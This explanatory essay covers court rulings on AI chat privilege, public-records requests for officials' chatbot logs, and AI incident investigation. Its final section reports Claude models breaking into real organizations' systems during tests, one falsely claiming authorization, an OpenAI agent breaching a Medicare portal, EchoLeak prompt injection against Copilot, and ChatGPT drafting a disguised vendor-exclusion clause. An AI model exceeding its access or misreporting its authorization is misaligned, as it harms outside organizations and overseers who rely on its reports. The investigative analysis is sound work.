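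Rakoff treated typing into a chatbot as telling something to a third party, while Patti treated it as using a tool. Rakoff also rejected *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 decision by a magistrate judge in his own district that had protected a plaintiff's litigation material without requiring that a lawyer direct its preparation. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls his refusal of work-product protection surprising. His ruling on privilege surprised lawyers less because ethics opinions had already warned that public AI tools could put privilege at risk, as Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* notes.

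### Later rulings

In March, Dominguez Braswell (2026) followed Patti in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, another discrimination case in which a worker represented himself. The opinion distinguishes *Heppner* as a criminal case in which the defendant acted apart from his lawyer. It also disputes that sharing words with an AI company ends any claim to privacy, since nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's servers and people do not give up all confidentiality by using Gmail. Dominguez Braswell thought the case for privacy was arguably stronger with chatbots, because they "simulate empathy, foster trust" and invite people to reveal more.

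Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight opinions on AI inputs and outputs in roughly four months, all from trial-level courts and none binding on other courts. In one of them, *Tym v. Cerno*, the judge adopted *Morgan*'s reasoning "at this time and for this case only". The main rulings on users' own chats are these:

| Case | Court | Who wrote the prompts | Result |
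|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | Federal, New York, criminal | A defendant acting without his lawyers | No protection |
| *Warner* | Federal, Michigan, civil | A plaintiff representing herself | Work product |
| *Morgan* | Federal, Colorado, civil | A plaintiff representing himself | Work product, but he had to name the tool |
| *Tate Group* | Texas Business Court, civil | An executive of the company that sued | Work product for most of the chats |
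| *Assini* | New York state court, civil | A defendant representing himself | Judge quashed a subpoena to OpenAI |
| *Shealy* | Massachusetts state court, civil | The romantic partner of a man who had a lawyer | No protection |

Baker Donelson distinguishes the cases by whether the user is both party and advocate. That accounts for every row except *Tate Group*, where the party was a company. Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant's AI Conversations* explains that the judge in that case relied on Texas's work product rule. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that he read the chats privately and expressly rejected *Heppner*. The Texas Lawbook cautions that the decision is a non-final minute entry, so it indicates the court's approach but doesn't settle the law.

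*Shealy* shows that *Heppner*'s reasoning can also apply in civil cases. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney*, Earl Wade Shealy, Jr. received a letter about a possible default on a debt and sent it to his partner, who had ChatGPT draft a reply. The Massachusetts judge held that neither the partner nor ChatGPT was Shealy's "representative". The judge also wrote that "AI is a tool not a person", and concluded that its output could not contain a lawyer's thinking. Patti had used almost the same words to support the opposite conclusion, because a tool could not receive a disclosure. Both inferences are reasonable, so calling AI a tool doesn't decide these cases. It would help more to ask whose thinking the chat reveals, and prompts usually reveal far more of the user's thinking than the answers do.

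None of these rulings would clearly protect the dehumidifier manager's prompt. She asked a business question before anyone had threatened to sue, and no lawyer had told her to ask it. Her company could argue that she was already preparing for litigation, but the duty to preserve evidence begins at about the same point as work-product protection, so the company would come close to admitting that it should have been saving her logs. Its claim to protection would be much stronger if its lawyer had asked her to put the question to a business version of the assistant.

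### What a protected user may still have to reveal

Even judges who protect the text of a chat may require the user to reveal other details about it. The plaintiff in *Morgan* had to name any AI tool he had used with his former employer's confidential information, because he could not show how the name would reveal his strategy. In *Tate Group*, the company had to identify all the discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT. Expert witnesses get less protection than the parties. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a federal case in which an expert's team used AI prompts to choose documents for her. The court ruled that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of them.

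Judges are also restricting what people may put into AI tools. *Morgan* allows confidential material only in services whose contracts forbid training on it and allow deletion. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that this excludes most free and cheap tools, and so most disadvantages people who cannot afford a lawyer. Although they can keep their chats private, they may not be able to use an affordable chatbot on the most important documents.

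Users may also be unable to promise a court that files given to an AI tool can be deleted. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, describes a trademark case between Airbnb and Alan Tillman, who represents himself. Tillman gave OpenAI's Codex access to a folder on his own computer that held Airbnb's confidential files. He insisted that he had uploaded nothing, but on December 2, 2026 the judge held that giving the program access amounted to submitting the files to it. The protective order required him to certify first that he could delete them from the AI tool. Tillman said he could erase his own copies but, like most consumers, could not vouch for "provider-controlled retention or backup systems".

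### How police and opponents get the chats

The simplest source of a user's AI conversations is often the user's own phone or computer. TechSpot reports that in many cases police do not need to get records from an AI company, and the agents who searched Heppner's home did not need Anthropic's help.

Police can also get information from the provider. TechSpot reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around then, so this was roughly one account in ten million. The figure is almost a year old, does not show how often the data included the text of conversations, and does not cover chats that police found on seized devices.

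AI companies sometimes contact law enforcement about a user without being asked. OpenAI contacted the FBI about Darren Zhou, a Florida user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The FBI told local police, who found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. Zhou pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation. OpenAI has not said how often it makes such reports.

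In a civil case, an opponent can demand the chats from the user. Advocate Magazine's *Defending client-AI communications in California discovery* warns plaintiffs' lawyers to expect requests for "all communications with any artificial intelligence platform" related to a claim. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* (2026) explains that opponents hope to find a dated record of the theories a person dropped and the weaknesses they admitted. Once a lawsuit is expected, deleting relevant chats would risk penalties for destroying evidence (spoliation).

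The opponent can also send a subpoena to the AI company, as the plaintiffs did in a business dispute in New York. They wanted the prompts, uploads and outputs that John Recchio, who was representing himself, had used to prepare his filings, and any chats that mentioned the plaintiffs or the case. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, found *Morgan* persuasive and therefore quashed the subpoena, but warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation. The decision helped him because he learned of the subpoena in time to object. It would be less helpful to someone whose chats had nothing to do with preparing a case.

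A Washington Post review found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases in the two years to August 2026. The true number is surely higher, because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public. One case was brought by the teenager who had asked ChatGPT about his father's remark on a million-dollar settlement. He was suing social media companies over harm to his mental health, and their lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. A lawyer at Morgan & Morgan told the Post that the messages did not affect the outcome, but the companies still learned of the boy's private question, and it then became public.

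### The argument over an "AI privilege"

In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to preserve deleted chats, Sam Altman called for something like an "AI privilege" in a social media post. He thought talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. In a privacy case in August 2026, however, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had accepted terms that "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Rakoff relied on similar terms from Anthropic when he found that Heppner's chats were not confidential. If OpenAI wants courts to treat chats as confidential, it could start by promising more confidentiality in its terms.

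Ira Robbins opposed the idea in a November 2025 essay, *Against an AI Privilege*, which Rakoff quoted. Robbins argues that every recognized privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. A user has no such relationship with Claude.

Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that builds AI for courts, think Rakoff asked the wrong question. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) summarize the pair's article and reply to it in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*. McCormack and Klapper argue that a court should first ask whether information is privileged, and then whether using a technology waived the privilege. They believe the rule on third parties exists to prevent three risks: that the recipient will testify, have to produce the information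 or choose to reveal it. They would find a waiver only where the technology creates one of those risks. They see Claude as closer to cloud-based word processing than to a person who hears a secret.

Langan and colleagues answer that using Claude does carry some risk of further disclosure, because a model may reproduce text it was trained on. Researchers have extracted names and phone numbers from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and large parts of copyrighted books from more recent systems, including Claude. But Langan and colleagues concede that the risk to an individual prompt is theoretical and may be very small. Their argument about work product is more convincing, because a trial judge had little room to depart from Second Circuit precedent. This argument supports Rakoff's decision more than it supports the precedent itself, which the appeals court could still reconsider.

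The company that runs the model poses a more ordinary risk. Contractors have read and rated real ChatGPT conversations, and all five companies in Christakis's study reserve the right to human review, although McCormack and Klapper say that no human reads a privileged communication during training. Courts can also force a company to produce stored chats. McCormack and Klapper list this risk themselves, so their test might not have protected Heppner. The test is poor anyway, because a client's email to a lawyer is privileged even though a court could force the email provider to produce messages. The comparison with email and cloud storage that they based the test on is better. It would protect a client who uses an AI system to organize notes for a lawyer, but not one who only wants Claude's opinion.

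### Does the reason for privilege apply to a machine?

The usual justification for privilege is that people must speak freely to get proper help. A client who hides damaging facts gets bad legal advice. The US Supreme Court recognized a privilege for psychotherapy on similar grounds in 1996. This part of the argument also applies to AI, because a chatbot cannot give a useful answer about a dangerous product or a drinking problem if the user leaves out the embarrassing facts.

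But the argument also assumes that people will hold back without a privilege, and hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots without one. Some don't know the risk. *Morgan* cites research showing that people often share sensitive information without understanding what happens to it. These users may become more guarded as more chats appear in court, but researchers would have to study their behavior to find out.

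Privilege also hides evidence, but the public gets something in return. A lawyer who hears about three overheating dehumidifiers owes the client competent advice, can lose their license for serious misconduct and may not help conceal a fraud. The manager's AI assistant, which gave her a wrong answer, owed her no such duties. Robbins is right that existing privileges come with obligations that today's chatbots lack, but a legislature could create similar obligations. It could require a service for legal or medical questions to keep chats confidential, exclude them from training and accept liability for bad advice. It could then give those chats some protection in court.

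A privilege for every AI conversation would be much too broad. People usually know when they are consulting a lawyer, but they use the same chat window for recipes, legal questions and threats. Such a privilege could have covered Zhou's plans to hurt his ex-girlfriend and the advice that Krafton's chief executive got about avoiding the earnout. Exceptions for crime and fraud might let courts see Zhou's plans, but perhaps not the earnout advice.

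It makes more sense to protect what people write while preparing a case, whether or not they have a lawyer and whatever software they use. Most of the civil rulings already support this approach, and an opponent could still obtain the underlying facts, such as the three complaints and the test report. Defendants like Heppner would benefit too if the Second Circuit changed its rule. The teenager who asked what his father meant probably would not, because he was trying to understand a remark rather than prepare his case. To protect him, a judge would have to limit the companies' demand to the chats that were relevant to his claims.

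## AI conversations as public records

Freedom of information laws let members of the public request a government body's records without filing a lawsuit or showing that anyone has done anything wrong. Since 2025, reporters in the United States and Britain have used these laws to ask for officials' ChatGPT logs, with very different results.

When a government body receives a request for an AI conversation, retention law determines whether it had to keep the conversation and for how long, and freedom of information law determines whether it must release what it has. One duty can apply without the other. For example, an agency may have to keep a police file for decades without showing it to the public, or release a trivial email that it could lawfully have deleted the week before. But a body that has lawfully deleted a conversation has nothing to release, so retention law often determines the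 outcome of a request.

### When a prompt becomes a US federal record

The US National Archives, which supervises how federal agencies keep their records, issued guidance on AI under the Federal Records Act on August 21, 2026. The cover note, *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (2026), limits the guidance to records management, so the guidance doesn't decide what agencies must give to people who request records or to opponents in court.

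The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* states that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. The act defines a record as information that an agency "made or received" in connection with public business and that the agency has preserved or that is "appropriate for preservation" because of its content or its value as evidence.

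Under the guidance, an agency does not necessarily "receive" an AI answer that is only stored on the servers behind ChatGPT or Claude. The agency does receive it if someone downloads the answer, or otherwise captures it in an agency system, and uses it for official purposes. Material can be appropriate for preservation even if no existing policy covers it, as long as the agency has a legal or business need to keep it.

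To decide a particular case, the agency looks at what happened to the material. It asks whether staff:

- used it in official business;
- relied on it in making a decision;
- circulated it to others;
- integrated it into the agency's systems;
- had it under the agency's control;
- must keep it to meet a business or legal obligation.

The guidance does not rank these factors or specify how many are enough. It lists prompts as likely records if someone has saved them in an agency system and either circulated them or used them for more than personal convenience. For example, an agency may decide that staff who use AI to search for documents must keep their prompts in the case file, because the agency may later have to explain the search to a court.

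The National Archives treats complete logs, which it calls audit trails, in the same way. A log that an employee switches on to refresh her own memory is probably a personal file. If an agency automatically logs everything its employees do, storing the logs does not by itself make them federal records.

Whether an AI conversation is a federal record can depend on how it is used. For example, an employee with logging switched on might ask an AI platform some early questions for a white paper. If her assignment then changes and she never shares the answers, uses them or saves them in an agency system, the conversation is probably not a record. But if an agency's security staff suspect an employee of misusing resources, extract a log of that person's AI use and rely on it in an investigation, the log becomes a federal record.

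An agency can destroy a federal record only under an approved schedule, but two schedules allow it to destroy some records quickly. The first covers "transitory" records, which the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for financial or legal obligations. It can destroy these once it no longer needs them. The second covers "intermediary" records, which staff use to create a later record. The agency can destroy these as soon as the later record exists. If the AI's output becomes an email or a final report, the agency keeps it as long as any other email or report of that kind.

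Whether the government keeps a prompt can therefore depend on whether someone chose to save it, share it or use it. Two employees could ask the same question and get the same answer, but only the one who emailed it to a colleague would clearly have made a record. This is practical, since few people would want an archive of every abandoned query, but it also gives employees some control over what evidence they leave. An employee who relies on an answer to make a decision may well have created a record, but if the conversation stays in a ChatGPT window, the agency may never learn about it.

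### States that start from the opposite presumption

The Washington State Archives' *Electronic Records Management* (2024) states that the input and output of AI conversations are public records for retention purposes if they relate to public business, even if the employee used a personal account. It does not cover disclosure and refers agencies to their lawyers or the state attorney general's office on that question.

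In North Carolina, a government employee's AI prompts and the outputs are both public records if they are connected with public business, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (2026). State law covers anything "made" or "received" in that connection, and an employee makes a prompt and receives an output. The agency must release both on request unless an exception applies. This is a university's legal analysis, and no North Carolina court has yet applied the act to a chatbot log.

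The two approaches differ most over conversations stored on a company's servers. Under the federal guidance, an agency may not have "received" these. The UNC School of Government argues that a North Carolina agency probably has them if an employee can retrieve them at any time. It cites a 2023 case in which Charlotte refused to release city council members' survey answers because only its consultant, Ernst & Young, had them. The state's Court of Appeals rejected that argument because the city's contract entitled it to the data, and warned that the city's reading would create "a clear path to hide huge swaths of governmental work".

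North Carolina is less strict about how long agencies must keep these conversations. Its schedules let them destroy many drafts and working papers after approving the final version, unless the earlier material is still needed to support the conclusions. Much of an employee's exchange with a chatbot would qualify. But if a manager asks Claude to help choose between two job candidates, the agency may have to keep the conversation with its personnel records. In practice, a North Carolina employee can generally delete a work conversation only if a schedule allows it, whereas a federal employee can delete a "non-record" without that permission.

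Elsewhere, the law is unsettled. CSDA's *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026), written for California's special districts, lists as open questions whether agencies there must retain employees' prompts and whether they must disclose the outputs.

### Prompts as private notes in Kentucky and Pennsylvania

In September 2025, Josh Wood asked Louisville's government for every work-related ChatGPT conversation from the mayor's office since the start of the year. The city refused, and the Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025) upheld the refusal under an exemption for notes and preliminary drafts.

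The decision exempts prompts and outputs for different reasons. It likens prompts to the "initial notes" with which an employee begins a draft. It treats outputs as always being preliminary drafts, because the city's policy requires a human to review all AI material. Wood argued that typing into ChatGPT was more like a conversation with an outside organization, which the exemption would not cover. The Kentucky Attorney General replied that the logs only documented the use of "a software tool", and the conversation was kept from the public on that basis. Courts have split over the same comparison in privilege cases.

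A footnote limits the ruling by tying it to Louisville's policy and leaving open the possibility that a ChatGPT output could record an agency's final action. A policy that requires review does not prove that anyone reviewed the output. The decision accepts the city's general account of how staff used ChatGPT and does not examine any particular conversation. If an employee had pasted an answer straight into a letter, the policy would still have classified that answer as a draft.

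Brummett (2026), in *“Preliminary” by Policy?*, a post for the Kentucky Law Journal, considers the decision sound and draws advice from it. Agencies that want to limit what they release, Brummett says, should require human review, forbid copying and pasting, and define AI use as help with drafting. Brummett adds that agencies may not subvert the purpose of the open records law. It is hard to see how a requester could tell if they did, because the policy helps agencies withhold the logs that would show whether staff obeyed it.

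Pennsylvania reached a similar result in February 2026. WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* reports that the broadcaster WITF had asked more than two dozen state agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs. Governor Josh Shapiro's office argued that the logs were notes for employees' "own personal use" and internal deliberations before a decision, and the state's Office of Open Records largely agreed. The exemptions for notes and drafts were already among those that agencies there cited most often. Melissa Melewsky, a media lawyer quoted by WPSU (2026), considers them too broad. She also notes that each chat is presumed public until an agency proves that an exemption applies.

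WITF obtained one log, in which an employee asked ChatGPT to summarize a think tank's article on zoning reform and then asked whether other states had succeeded with such policies. Shapiro's Housing Action Plan later used similar language. The administration said the summary "did not meaningfully influence" the plan. That may well be true, since housing advocates commonly make the same proposals. But one log is not enough to test the statement, and the administration withheld the others.

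### Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history

In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told an interviewer that he often talked to ChatGPT. Chris Stokel-Walker, a reporter for New Scientist, asked Kyle's department for his whole ChatGPT history. In its *Response* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) refused on grounds of cost. Kyle's account contained both private and official chats, and only the official ones fell under the Freedom of Information Act. The department estimated that separating them in the exported data would exceed the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of work.

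In its refusal, the department also suggested that Stokel-Walker ask instead for a plain text copy of the prompts and responses that Kyle had made as secretary of state. The department received a request in those words the same day, February 11, and DSIT's *FOI2025-00120* (2025) records that it released the text a month later. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would suit a minister seeking a wide audience, and what "quantum" meant, according to The Independent.

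No court or tribunal ruled on the request, and one department's decision to release chats does not bind another, so New Scientist overstated the effect when it later described the release as setting a legal precedent and changing the country's freedom of information laws. The case did show that a department could find a minister's chats, separate the official ones and publish them within the cost limit.

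Most later requests failed. When someone asked for the official AI chats of four other ministers in the department, DSIT's *Response* (2025) refused the request as "vexatious", a category that includes sincere requests that would be grossly burdensome to answer. The reasons it gave refer to material unrelated to Kyle's ChatGPT history and to an email with a particular subject line. The requester had mentioned neither, so the department had probably reused text from another refusal. On the same day, DSIT's *Response* (2025) to a different person stated that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT officially. Both replies could be accurate if the ministers had used other AI systems, which only the first request covered, but neither requester could have worked that out.

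Some refusals were easier to justify. One person asked for every UK minister's chatbot records and the related policies and emails. DSIT's *Response* (2025) refused the request on cost grounds and suggested asking about a named minister and a range of dates. Stokel-Walker also asked for the department's internal messages about the Kyle story and was told the request was vexatious.

Other bodies had no records to release. The ONS's *FOI reference* reply says that the national statistician did not use the chatbots in question. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* reports no logged access to ChatGPT by ministers from government-managed devices. That search would have missed any use on a minister's own phone, and the government keeps its access logs for only six months.

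The most important gap concerned Redbox, an AI assistant built for the civil service. Thousands of officials used it, but departments told *New Scientist* that they did not keep the prompts. In Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025), the data protection specialist Jon Baines called this surprising, but noted that courts have not required public bodies to keep records before archiving. People in Britain therefore have a right to see official chats that exist, but little power to make a department keep them.

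The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the act, addressed the subject in May 2026. ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) was mainly a response to officials struggling with long, inaccurate requests that people had written with AI. The guidance itself, ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, also confirms that the act covers AI outputs that staff generate for work, "along with the prompts used", if the authority holds them. An authority must search the AI tool if the tool keeps past conversations, and it cannot withhold an answer just for being wrong.

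The ICO also tells authorities to move official material out of the chatbot and into their ordinary records systems, with suitable retention periods. This would help with both problems in the Kyle case, since staff would separate private chats from official ones before anyone requested them. It would not have produced the missing Redbox prompts, and it does not change the cost and burden exemptions.

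### What the released logs contain

The largest press disclosure came from Washington State, where two public broadcasters asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages (Sanford, 2025, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*). The reporting focuses on Bellingham and Everett because they replied fastest and most fully.

In most of the logs, employees used ChatGPT for routine tasks such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails. They also used it for work that residents would probably assume a person had done. A Bellingham official pasted in an email from an older man who could not afford his utility bills, and asked ChatGPT for "a sympathetic response". In Everett, ChatGPT turned a three-sentence prompt into the mayor's entire letter urging a congressman to support a bill on police drones.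 City guidance called for labels on AI material released to the public for policy decisions, but none of the records the reporters reviewed had one.

The logs also show employees catching errors. ChatGPT made up passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and cited a state law that does not exist. When ChatGPT found "significant concerns" about rapid development in 29 public comments, an Everett employee replied that the comments seemed to support more housing. Everett's published plan includes long passages from ChatGPT but, as far as the reporters could tell, no factual errors. This is some evidence that human review works, and it is available only because the city released the drafts.

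KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to 'exclude' vendor from city contract* (2026) reconstructs a conversation with more serious consequences, in which a city employee used ChatGPT while choosing new billing software. After several companies gave demonstrations, the employee reported that colleagues strongly preferred VertexOne, but the city's purchasing manager insisted on competitive bids. The employee then asked ChatGPT for requirements that would "favor" VertexOne over a rival, Origin SmartCity, and later told it to tailor one requirement to exclude Origin "without explicitly saying so".

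As requested, ChatGPT wrote a neutral-sounding ban on software that relies on another company's platform. The city included that text word for word in its list of requirements. VertexOne won the five-year, $2.7 million contract with a bid about $1 million higher than second-place Origin's.

The log is good evidence that the employee wanted to exclude a bidder. It does not show that the wording changed the result, because every member of the selection committee gave VertexOne full marks in every category except cost. The records also contained no sign that the employee had a financial motive. Bellingham opened an independent investigation after the reporters asked about the messages, and the mayor said there was more context to consider. A procurement lawyer told KNKX that cases like this usually come to light through a whistleblower, but this one emerged through a routine records request.

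*GovChat*, a later study, used public records requests to gather a larger collection of 3,216 chat threads from 2023 to 2026, covering 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota. About 20% of the threads concerned policy analysis, 16% contracting and 10% public outreach. Of the legal citations the chatbots generated, 19% contained errors. That figure covers citations in the chats and does not measure how many of the errors reached a published document or a decision.

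These collections contain only what governments kept, found and agreed to release. *GovChat* has no threads from Kentucky or Pennsylvania, where officials successfully resisted requests. The Washington cities redacted some chats, including details of a police investigation. Several logs end with the employee asking ChatGPT how to export a chat history, which suggests that staff gathered their own records and could have left some out.

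The Washington request also returned no chats from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT and Claude for work but had not been logged in, so nothing was saved. She described that work as "transitory" and said she now logs in. The released logs therefore cannot show how often officials in general misuse chatbots. They may well understate misuse, since an employee with something to hide could stay logged out.

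### Whether officials need room for rough thoughts

Officials who want to withhold their chats mainly argue that people make better decisions if they can discuss bad ideas first. The Kentucky Attorney General warned that releasing early thoughts would destroy the "full and frank" discussion that produces official action. Brummett adds that employees might suppress contrary opinions, and that the public might mistake a rejected idea for the government's position. Federal law and Washington State law have similar exemptions, although Washington cities still released thousands of pages.

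Some of the Washington chats support this argument. One Bellingham employee asked how to persuade the city to fund climate action, and another person wanted advice on helping a worker with ADHD. Publishing such questions could embarrass people who had done nothing wrong and discourage others from asking.

But the Kentucky decision asserts that disclosure would silence people without citing evidence about how employees behave, although researchers have measured the effects of openness on officials' speech in other settings. The exemption also developed to protect discussions "between and among public employees and officials", in which a subordinate may fear contradicting a boss. ChatGPT faces no such pressure, so only the employee's side of the conversation needs protecting for the sake of candor. The case for withholding the outputs is therefore weaker than the case for withholding the prompts.

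Kentucky's other reason is that any thoughts an agency adopts will appear in its final document, which the public can read. The Bellingham case is a counterexample. The final list of requirements contained the ban on third-party platforms but not the reason for it, because the employee had asked ChatGPT to conceal the reason. Anyone who read only the list would have seen an ordinary technical specification. Under Louisville's policy, the city could have tried to withhold both the prompt and the answer as notes and drafts. Someone at a federal agency might have argued that the chat was an intermediary record, which the agency could destroy once the list existed.

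A better exemption would depend on what the employee did with the output. There is a good case for keeping an idea private if the employee tried it out and dropped it. The case is much weaker once the employee copies the output into a contract, a letter or a policy, because the prompt may then be the only evidence of what the words were meant to do. Someone would have to compare the chats with the finished documents, which takes time, but reporters did this for Bellingham and Everett with far less access than the cities had.

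The need for candor is also a reason to limit who reads a conversation, but not to destroy it early. A city could refuse to give its employees' chats to a reporter and still keep them for an auditor or a court. The Kentucky decision blurs this distinction by quoting an older opinion that officials may destroy notes or keep them "at will". If Bellingham had destroyed its chats under such a rule, its investigator might have had only the finished requirements to read.

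## What logs show when an AI system has done harm

Bellingham's investigator has to explain one employee's choices. When an AI system itself does harm, an investigator also has to explain how the system came to do it, and the conversation's text is only part of the evidence.

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues adapt a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's mistake to the conditions of the flight and how the airline was run. They sort the causes of incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser) into three kinds, and match each kind with the records that could confirm or rule it out.

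*System factors* stay the same wherever people use the system. They include the training data, the training method, the developer's standing instructions and the software around the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that caused ChatGPT to flatter its users. The company suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked harmless, a cause that no user's log could have shown.

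*Contextual factors* are circumstances of the particular occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page containing malicious text. An agent makes a *cognitive error* when it overlooks or misunderstands information, chooses badly or carries out a sensible plan wrongly. The term describes visible behavior, whether or not the agent thinks as a person does.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal a user's confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

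| Kind of cause | Likely role in EchoLeak | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The software around the model caught neither the hidden instructions nor the private data on its way out | Logs from the filters, the system prompt, technical documentation, and a list of changes before and after the repair |
| Contextual | An outsider could put text in front of Copilot by sending an email | The email, the user's prompt, and details of the tools and data that Copilot could reach |
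| Cognitive | The model mistook the hidden text for the user's request, or distinguished the two and complied anyway | Reasoning text, outputs and actions, with their times |

Public advisories support only the outline of the middle column. They leave out the records in the last column, so outsiders can't tell why Copilot complied or whether Microsoft's fix dealt with the cause.

Those records contain private material and trade secrets, so Ezell and colleagues recommend sharing them in stages. A routine incident report would give the exact model version, describe the tools and include a redacted log. The developer would keep the full log, with anonymized user and session identifiers, for investigators who ask for it. After a severe incident, the developer would also give investigators secure access to the same version of the model so they could rerun the events.

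The framework does not work well for customers with zero data retention. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases, and suggest that strict rules on who qualifies could reduce misuse. That may be true, but an approved customer's agent can also fail by accident, and investigators would then have very little evidence.

### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

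On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In September, the company published a study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which revised both the number of incidents and the explanation for them.

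The July report relied on a search of about 141,000 test runs by an AI agent. In the September study, Anthropic admitted that this search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed it even though Anthropic had kept the records and knew what it was looking for. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no other incident as severe.

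In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning text. Anthropic later changed its explanation because it had trusted that text too much, and in September it wrote, "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed."

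The most serious case involved the model Claude Mythos 5. To test the model's stated belief, researchers showed each tool result it had received to a separate copy of the same model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the reasoning text showed clear recognition of such evidence in about 1% of actions. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but during the incident it kept interpreting it in a way that allowed it to continue.

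The researchers also reran the model from several points in the transcript after altering the evidence. At one point, clearer signs of a real target led the model to acknowledge that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet made the model abandon its original plan every time. Anthropic concluded that the model had shown "biased reasoning" and recklessness, and that its belief in a simulation did not adequately explain its conduct.

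The log of an unreleased research model was misleading in another way. In the transcript, the model recognizes a real company's name, declares the company off limits and stops. When researchers reran it from the same point, it backed off within ten steps in just 5.5% of runs, so the good outcome may have been luck. A log of one run is weak evidence of how a system usually behaves, and someone who read only this transcript might think the model was careful.

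Claude Opus 4.7 differed in that its reasoning text correctly identified the target as a real company. The model assumed that the exercise covered the company, and when researchers asked whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that it had none. Clear notices that access was forbidden changed its behavior, but clearer signs that the company was real did not. The three transcripts had at least two explanations, although in July they looked similar enough to share one.

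Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but the best clue came from its training records. The company had dropped some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because staff found the resulting version of Mythos 5 more usable. It now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior. Investigators would have needed more than the transcripts to distinguish what Ezell and colleagues would call a system factor (the training), a contextual factor (the open internet connection) and a cognitive error (the misreading of evidence).

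Other findings are less certain. Tools that interpret a model's internal activity gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it never wrote down, but these tools can produce false explanations. The model's answers also depended on how researchers asked. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions and 27% when told its answer was a private note. AI graders sorted much of the evidence, and staff could not check every judgment.

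Anthropic was also investigating its own product. It has agreed to give METR access to transcripts and employees for at least eight weeks, which should help, since even basic facts were hard to get right. On September 10, Anthropic corrected its statement that the research model had broken into several neighboring systems. The model had tried to get into several but succeeded with only one.

### A breach in Australia that OpenAI found weeks later

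Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months. OpenAI found a breach of an Australian government website sooner. The events are unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November 2026.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

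OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticized the company's response.

The log was needed up to 54 days after the event. If OpenAI had kept records of these runs for only 30 days, its default for API customers, it would have deleted this log more than three weeks before August 12. The published timeline gives no sign that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion on its own, so without the log it might have gone undetected.

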